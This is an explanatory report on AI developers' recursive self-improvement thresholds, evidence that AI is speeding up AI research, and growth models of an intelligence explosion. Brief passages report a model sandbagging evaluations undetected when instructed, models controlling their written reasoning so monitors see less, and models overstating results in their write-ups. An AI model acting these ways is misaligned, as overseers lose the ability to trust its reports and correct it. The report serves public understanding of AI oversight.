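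OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 3 September, placed the model below High for self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, the equivalent of solving 32 of them, which was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In another test, Astra had to make a small language model train faster on a single chip. It did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that Astra could design and run training at frontier scale.

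Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern. The two judgements are compatible, because an intern only has to do well-defined tasks under direction, while the High threshold requires as much impact as giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer.

The rating changed less than eleven weeks after the first assessment, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with it, remained below that level. OpenAI has therefore reached the point by which it wanted significant progress on its preparations for Critical.

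These ratings involve considerable judgement. OpenAI defines High by a model's effect on its researchers but tests models on separate tasks. A model could debug well but barely speed up research if researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips. It could also fail the hardest tasks and still save every researcher hours a day. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

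### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before what it is meant to predict, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Economists use building permits as a leading indicator of construction because builders need permits before they start work. A count of finished houses is more reliable evidence that construction happened, but it comes too late to help anyone prepare.

OpenAI's leading indicator for the Critical threshold is what a research agent can do. In principle, the company could test an agent before giving it much of the research, and hold it back if it was too capable. The lagging indicator is the speed of progress. With this indicator, OpenAI does not have to guess from test scores how much an agent will help, but it cannot observe the speedup until research has been much faster for months.

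At five times the 2024 pace, a new generation arrives every four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before meeting the test, equal to fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. If it means six, OpenAI would go through six or seven generations, equal to two and a half years of progress. These figures exclude progress made while the pace was still rising towards fivefold. A safety team that still took twenty weeks to study each generation, as it did in 2024, would finish studying one model just as its fifth successor arrived.

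*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 critique, estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate in roughly seven months at the fivefold pace. It contrasts this pace with Anthropic's twofold threshold. The gap is large, although the companies use different baselines. If OpenAI's research settled at four times its 2024 pace, with a new generation every five weeks, it would never meet the lagging test.

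In OpenAI's defence, the lagging indicator is only a backstop. A capable enough agent would reach Critical even without any measured acceleration, and the framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level. But this defence depends on the leading indicator working, and OpenAI does not define "superhuman". Thousands of agents might speed up research fivefold even if none of them was a better scientist than the company's best people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations for Critical in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has sections on evaluations for High and on "additional informational assessments", but none specifically for Critical.

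Capability tests also need replacing over time. By the time OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it had replaced two older self-improvement tests, one because models were scoring too close to the maximum and the other because some questions were impossible to answer under test conditions. A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it does not show that the model would underperform without being instructed to. The lagging indicator is harder to distort in this way, which is a good reason to keep it despite the delay.

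The May critique also objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, specify how to compare progress between releases, or say how many months "several" means. Its other objection is that the company certifies its own rating. The GPT-5.5 system card reported outside evaluations for every tracked category except self-improvement. The same was true of GPT-6 Astra, whose biological and cybersecurity abilities were tested by outside organisations.

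The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. This would be a leading indicator that outsiders could check. But task length doesn't measure the speed of research, and a company might speed up its research greatly by running enormous numbers of shorter tasks. The proposal would work better alongside OpenAI's speed test than in place of it.

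### The September 2026 position

In the September statement, OpenAI gave several reasons to automate research. Automation could make advanced intelligence cheaper, and the automated system could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. But the company wrote that these reasons did not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It wants that decision to depend on people's ability to keep control and on "informed democratic choices".

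OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" safely. Together, these remarks are consistent with pursuing the same goal more slowly, and the company still calls progress towards aligned self-improvement important for its mission. Pachocki says openly that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to remain at the frontier, though he does not think greatly accelerating the whole field is the right collective choice.

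OpenAI is more cautious than Google DeepMind about whether safety research will keep up with capabilities research. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up both about equally, at least at first, and their plan depends on this. OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Pachocki gives some evidence for the warning. He writes that OpenAI's main way of checking how its models generalise is to read the reasoning they write out before answering, and that it can rely on this less and less because the models are getting better at controlling what they write and can do more without writing anything.

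Some of this caution dates back to at least December 2025, when OpenAI launched a blog for its alignment researchers. The first post, *Hello World*, described their subject as how to develop and deploy AI safely, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". A footnote repeated an earlier statement that safety research could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached such systems. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. By September, the company had similar doubts about its own research programme.

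### Public tracking of self-improvement

OpenAI proposes that governments require AI developers, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It says it will keep publishing this information even without such a requirement, and hopes that companies will eventually share measurement standards. Its first disclosure covered how much researchers used agents, what they used them for and how often the agents succeeded.

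The proposal would partly make up for the information the public lacks when a developer uses its best systems internally. Legislators could see research speeding up before a much stronger model was released. Comparable figures from several companies would also help outsiders judge whether one developer's acceleration was unusual.

But OpenAI's statement does not specify which measures the law should require or who would check them. OpenAI calls its own methods preliminary and says it is uncertain how the easiest things to count, such as lines of code, relate to research progress. It also wants to protect proprietary information, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings show how much a company can remove for that reason.

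Requiring developers to report progress would not limit it, either. Pachocki goes further than the tracking proposal. He wants commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Tracking would be useful even before such rules exist, because it would be hard to write them without knowing how fast AI is speeding up research.

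### A continuous path with a possible stopping point

OpenAI's suggestion that it might stop before full self-improvement is consistent with the idea that it learns from each system how to make the next one safe. Even if capability develops continuously, a developer can decide to stop, and smooth progress makes it easier to stop in time because the developer can see a dangerous level approaching. OpenAI might also learn from its current systems that it doesn't know how to build the next one safely.

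OpenAI says on its safety page that a model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It suggests restricting such a model to secure settings or trusted users, or releasing the tools and technologies the model develops instead of the model. The last option would suit an automated researcher well, since OpenAI could publish the system's discoveries and keep it in-house. OpenAI also paused some training in the summer of 2026, which shows that it can interrupt its work.

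However, full self-improvement differs from the earlier steps because it removes people from the process of building the successor. Learning from each system requires people to study it and decide what to change, so full self-improvement could take away the means of correction just as mistakes became most serious. If earlier systems cannot show how to take that step safely, the continuous view fails where OpenAI most needs it. MIRI's objection to learning along the way is strongest here. OpenAI now accepts that it may have to stop short of full self-improvement, but it still expects to learn how to go further by building the systems that come before it.

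Smooth progress also has no obvious stopping point. Each increase in AI's share of the research may look minor, and a company that believes it must pursue self-improvement to stay at the frontier has a strong reason to allow it. Yet, as in the ten-step example, the last few percentage points can shorten a step from weeks to days. A developer that waited for a clear break in the trend might miss its last chance to stop safely.

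The two positions are therefore logically consistent, but OpenAI can act on both only if it recognises the stopping point before reaching it. The lagging indicator comes too late for that, so the company would have to rely on the leading one, a "superhuman" research scientist. OpenAI has not published a definition of what would count as one.

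## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic's threshold requires AI to have doubled the pace of progress, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires progress to be five times as fast as in 2024. Both companies therefore have to measure how much faster their research has become, and Anthropic also has to work out how much of the speedup is due to AI. The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe how the same company would have done without AI. Lines of code are easy to count but only loosely related to how fast models improve, which matters most and is hardest to measure.

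### Code, agents and experiments

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code the company merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80 per cent. Anthropic also found that the number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The exact multiple is uncertain because the same article elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which includes the first year of the rise.

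Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of research, because no one would have spent that long on them.

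By OpenAI's count, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By November, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

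These figures measure how much OpenAI relies on agents, but not how much useful work the agents do. In a day, an agent might only monitor a training run that never needs attention, or it might do work that would take a person a week.

The number of experiments is a slightly better measure of research progress. In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that it also had far more computing power, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without AI's help.

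A drop in demand for human help may be more convincing evidence of a speedup. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers go to office hours when they are stuck, so the decline suggests that agents are solving real problems for them.

In its November update, OpenAI classified lines of code and experiments as outputs. Researchers do produce them, but they are inputs to building a better model, and even a large number of experiments may yield nothing useful. OpenAI had said in September that overall progress probably would not rise as fast as these measures.

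Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

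The two companies' figures are not comparable, because they sort tasks differently. Anthropic also used a Claude model to judge Claude's success. More generally, success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The rate rises without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn to avoid the kinds of task that agents fail. It can also fall while the agents get better, if researchers start handing over harder work.

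### What researchers report and what trials find

Researchers know whether they are getting more done, at least in principle. In Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll, the median estimate of the gain from Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from an AI safety organisation, objects that "four times" could mean several things:

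- AI is as useful as having everyone at the company think, type and talk four times as fast.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many staff.
- The work people did last week would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is worth much more than the second, because four people rarely get four times as much done as one. The third may be worth least, since people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise skip.

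In the first sense, Redwood Research guessed that the true figure was about 1.55. It converts such figures into progress with a simple model, in which the pace of AI research is the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. If labour becomes four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The model attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs:

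(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

By the same arithmetic, a labour speedup of 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The disagreement over the poll is therefore about whether AI had made progress 20 per cent or 75 per cent faster. The exponents are rough guesses, and Redwood Research considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it observed. In Redwood Research's model, about 5.3-fold is enough. The post suggests that Anthropic's two figures are consistent only if the poll mostly captured respondents' general impressions. That seems likely, since Anthropic said many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact question.

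Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

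Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier research on overestimates. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

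METR has good reason to distrust self-reports. In a trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. On average, they overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points, so they typically believed it had made them faster. The tools of late 2026 are much better, so the trial is weak evidence of their effect, but people may be no better at judging how much time those tools save.

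In August 2025, METR began a new trial with more developers and newer tools, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They are probably the ones who gain most from it, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The trial is still the best available check on surveys, which probably overestimate the benefit.

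By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average uplift of about twelvefold from their most capable internal model, according to Brinsa. They voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It suggests that staff felt a large improvement after March, but a few very high answers can raise an average far above the median.

### Tests of research ability

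Anthropic runs a test that does not depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm. It gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

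These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups for real training. Comparing models is more useful, and the improvement in eleven months is striking. But much research, unlike this task, has neither a fixed goal nor a score that the model can check for itself within minutes.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It looked through real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the tested model had the better idea. The best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

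The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a tenth of researchers' decisions were weak and the rest strong, a model with these scores would beat the researchers about 24 per cent of the time overall. It could still be useful as an adviser, because a researcher can ignore its bad suggestions, whereas a model working alone would act on them.

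Models have done worse when asked to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their results are hard to interpret because both had already learned of the human method in training. This problem will recur, since any such test loses its value once models have learned the answer.

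In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. One training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and agents have done much better on at least one alignment problem with a clear numerical score. Still, the results fit Anthropic's judgement test and OpenAI's finding that its agents do little high-level planning.

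AI can speed up research even if it is bad at coming up with ideas, because people can supply them. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Tests of models working alone don't measure this benefit.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026 and described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly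 for analysing the data.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa, but it received their benchmark scores. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it rather than from its public release, so the investigation could include models that the company had never released and outsiders would have missed.

The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how such a combination can work, using an index of mathematics benchmarks. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is:

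P = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers can compare models that took different tests by finding the values of θ, b and a that best fit all the results together.

The formula also shows why easy benchmarks are a problem. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty is right half the time. A model three units above the difficulty is right about 95 per cent of the time, and a model four units above it is right about 98 per cent of the time. Near the top of a benchmark, one more unit of ability therefore raises the score by only three percentage points, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference. METR noted that models were scoring close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's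 benchmarks.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and its estimates varied with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
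| METR's overall judgement, including evidence beyond benchmarks | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The alternatives in the second row assume different distributions of task difficulty, and METR thought that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A pace of 1.1 times would mean almost no acceleration.

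METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the low starting point. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, so the gap is a reason to treat 1.9 as uncertain.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported, without mentioning that restriction, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how far the scores reflect broader real-world abilities.

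#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, but AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by the time of the assessment. The 80 per cent figure is METR's tentative judgement rather than a calculation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI.

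If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That would take a labour speedup of a little under fourfold in Redwood Research's model, or nearer tenfold by Cotra's estimate. Both are far above the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed for the spring. Either AI became much more useful to Anthropic within months, or the spring guess was too low, or METR's estimate is too high, and more than one of these could be true.

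Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The acceleration up to October therefore came mainly from people working with AI, and AI had barely begun to do research on its own.

#### What outsiders cannot check

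Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says they also covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Readers can examine some of the evidence that the pace doubled, but they mostly have to trust METR about why.

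Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

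Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That check would have helped show whether safety research was keeping pace, which neither the AECI scores nor the 80 per cent estimate can do.

### Other reasons for faster progress

AI progress has sped up before without much help from automated research. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards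 for good results.

At that time Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A change in training methods can therefore roughly double the pace on benchmarks by itself, so another doubling would not prove that AI was responsible. Epoch AI also found that METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete began rising about 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Anthropic now cites that measure as evidence that AI is improving faster, because the length doubles about every four months instead of every seven, but some of that change seems to predate the coding agents.

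Reasoning models may also affect METR's comparison. Its earlier period began in March 2024, about six months before the first one appeared. If Anthropic progressed slowly in those months by later standards, its pace since October 2025 will look more impressive. Brinsa mentions a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025, which would have the same effect. But AI was already helping with research during part of the earlier period, which would make AI's contribution look smaller.

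The speedup may be narrower than a general index suggests. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit across those three used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. All three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily use the result to train the next model.

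The fourth measure, based on an unusual machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at the test and cannot use outside tools, so recent training may have prepared them less well for it. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every ability improves as fast as the best-measured ones.

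Money is another possible cause of the speedup. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but a company can also spend revenue on researchers and on compute for their experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

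A single unusually good model can also look like a change in trend. METR could see the scores of newer, unreleased models, which, according to Brinsa, made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. This evidence is one of the better reasons to take the acceleration seriously, though it does not identify the cause.

### The evidence for Google DeepMind

Most of the evidence about AI's contribution at Google DeepMind comes from the company's own statements. Its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon found no significant overall acceleration. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with recent gains but did not say how much it contributed.

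Outsiders can compare how good Google's models and its rivals' models are at release, but this does not show how much of the research AI did. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it about two weeks later. METR's 1.4 figure does not show AI's contribution to Google's research either, because it combines Google's models with those of many other developers.

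Google may have gained less from automated research than Anthropic. It may also set a higher bar than Anthropic for calling an acceleration "significant". Anthropic might describe the same automation of separate tasks as a modest speedup. Knowing the share of computing power that Google's agents control, or the number of experiments each researcher runs, would make the comparison less speculative.

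## When a research feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Each discovery makes AI better at research, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled doesn't show what the pace will be next year. Google DeepMind's safety plan compares the two effects using a growth model that economists apply to technology in general, and much of the argument about an "intelligence explosion" concerns a single number in that model.

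### The growth model step by step

In this model, software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. The number in dispute is r, the returns to research effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

Suppose r is 1 and people have done 100 units of research. The next doubling of efficiency takes 100 more units, the one after that takes 200, and the one after that 400, because ideas get harder to find. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Progress by a workforce of fixed size would therefore slow down whatever the value of r.

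Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research done per month. To find how the length of a doubling changes from one to the next, divide the growth in the research needed by the growth in the workforce:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

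If the first doubling takes six months, three values of r give very different futures:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | 0.71 times | The same | 2 times |
| First four doublings (months) | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | About 20 months | 5 years | About 500 years |

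When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 20 months. But Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. When r is 1, growth is exponential and steady. When r is 0.5, AI keeps improving AI, but ever more slowly. Cotra has called the accelerating and fading outcomes "foom" and "fizzle".

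Acceleration of this kind with fixed hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. A company that also bought more chips could accelerate with a lower r.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and models in one test of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The 20 million figure assumes that AI as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than present models, which may be optimistic.

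### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research. If efficiency doubled three times while research doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and uses the number of tests as the research input. The result is the estimate of 0.83 that Google DeepMind's plan cites. At that value each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, so the loop would fade slowly.

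The estimates above 1 that the plan cites for computer vision and three other fields are weaker. Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing papers. Some of the estimates also measured the wrong kind of efficiency. Learning from fewer examples, for instance, does not determine how many AI researchers a chip can run. Research in general has much lower returns. Estimates for the whole American economy range from 0.25 to 0.32, which would make each doubling take four to eight times as long as the one before.

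Newer estimates are higher but not much more certain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used counts of published papers to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The whole 90 per cent range was above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21), and one of the other ranges started at 0.38.

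Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision research that residual connections, a design feature language models depend on, drew heavily on. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, while a weighted average of staff and compute doubled about 1.7 times, which puts r at about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI used.

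Ho and Whitfill also calculated what would happen if research needed compute for experiments and the compute supply stopped growing. In their baseline case, this correction divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1. How much experiments limit research is disputed, but an estimate of r means little without an assumption about it.

Chan and colleagues leave that limit out for simplicity. They average the 2025 estimates and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, at which point progress that would take a year at the present pace takes about five weeks.

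Their averaged figures imply that twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers made only twice the progress, as in the table above, the explosion would still happen, but later. Each doubling would take about 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold rise would take about 23 months.

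Other errors could push r in either direction. Compute grew quickly during the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, and they treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues note that any number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability are worth more than the model assumes, and r is too low.

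The model may also fail when progress is very fast, which is the case that matters most. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in the model infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the quality of existing software limits how much extra research can help at any one time. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate.

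The evidence doesn't establish whether r is above or below 1. Over the first few doublings, the difference matters less than the attention paid to this threshold suggests. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 24 months with an r of 1.2 and about 41 months with an r of 0.83. A safety team would struggle with either pace if each doubling brought a substantially more capable model.

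### While people still do part of the research

The calculation so far assumes full automation, which no company has reached. Let s be AI's share of the research, in the sense that doubling the AI workforce multiplies total research by 2^s. With full automation s is 1. If s is 0.5, twice as much AI labour gives about 41 per cent more research. The ratio between one doubling and the next becomes:

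2^(1/r − s)

Progress accelerates only if s is greater than 1/r. If r is 2, AI has to supply more than half the research. If r is 1.4, it has to supply more than 71 per cent, and if r is 1 or less, no fixed share is enough. The share covers everything that research requires, not only the code.

AI's share is not fixed, however. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. A rising share speeds up research by itself, even while s is below 1/r. That source of acceleration ends once AI does all the work, and whether progress keeps speeding up then depends on r.

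Some studies examine how this loop behaves without AI's help, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the report for the finding that past software discoveries do not make later ones easy enough to produce acceleration by themselves. Any acceleration therefore has to come from AI doing research. In newer theoretical work, Davidson, Thomas Houlden and colleagues found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks proved hard to automate. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

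Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up progress with no growth in staff or compute. Their rough calculation, published in September 2026, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and runs as follows:

1. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
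2. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points.
3. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or the pace will fall. This takes about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

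The 9 per cent is probably too high for that period, because the staff's estimate was probably inflated and researchers' labour is only part of research effort. If labour counted for half, a fourfold gain would double research effort, and each point would add only about 4 per cent. But both figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest few points may have been worth far more than the first few. The calculation also came before METR published its assessment.

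So even if AI helped Anthropic's researchers enough to double the pace at which they improve its models, that gain could still fade if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

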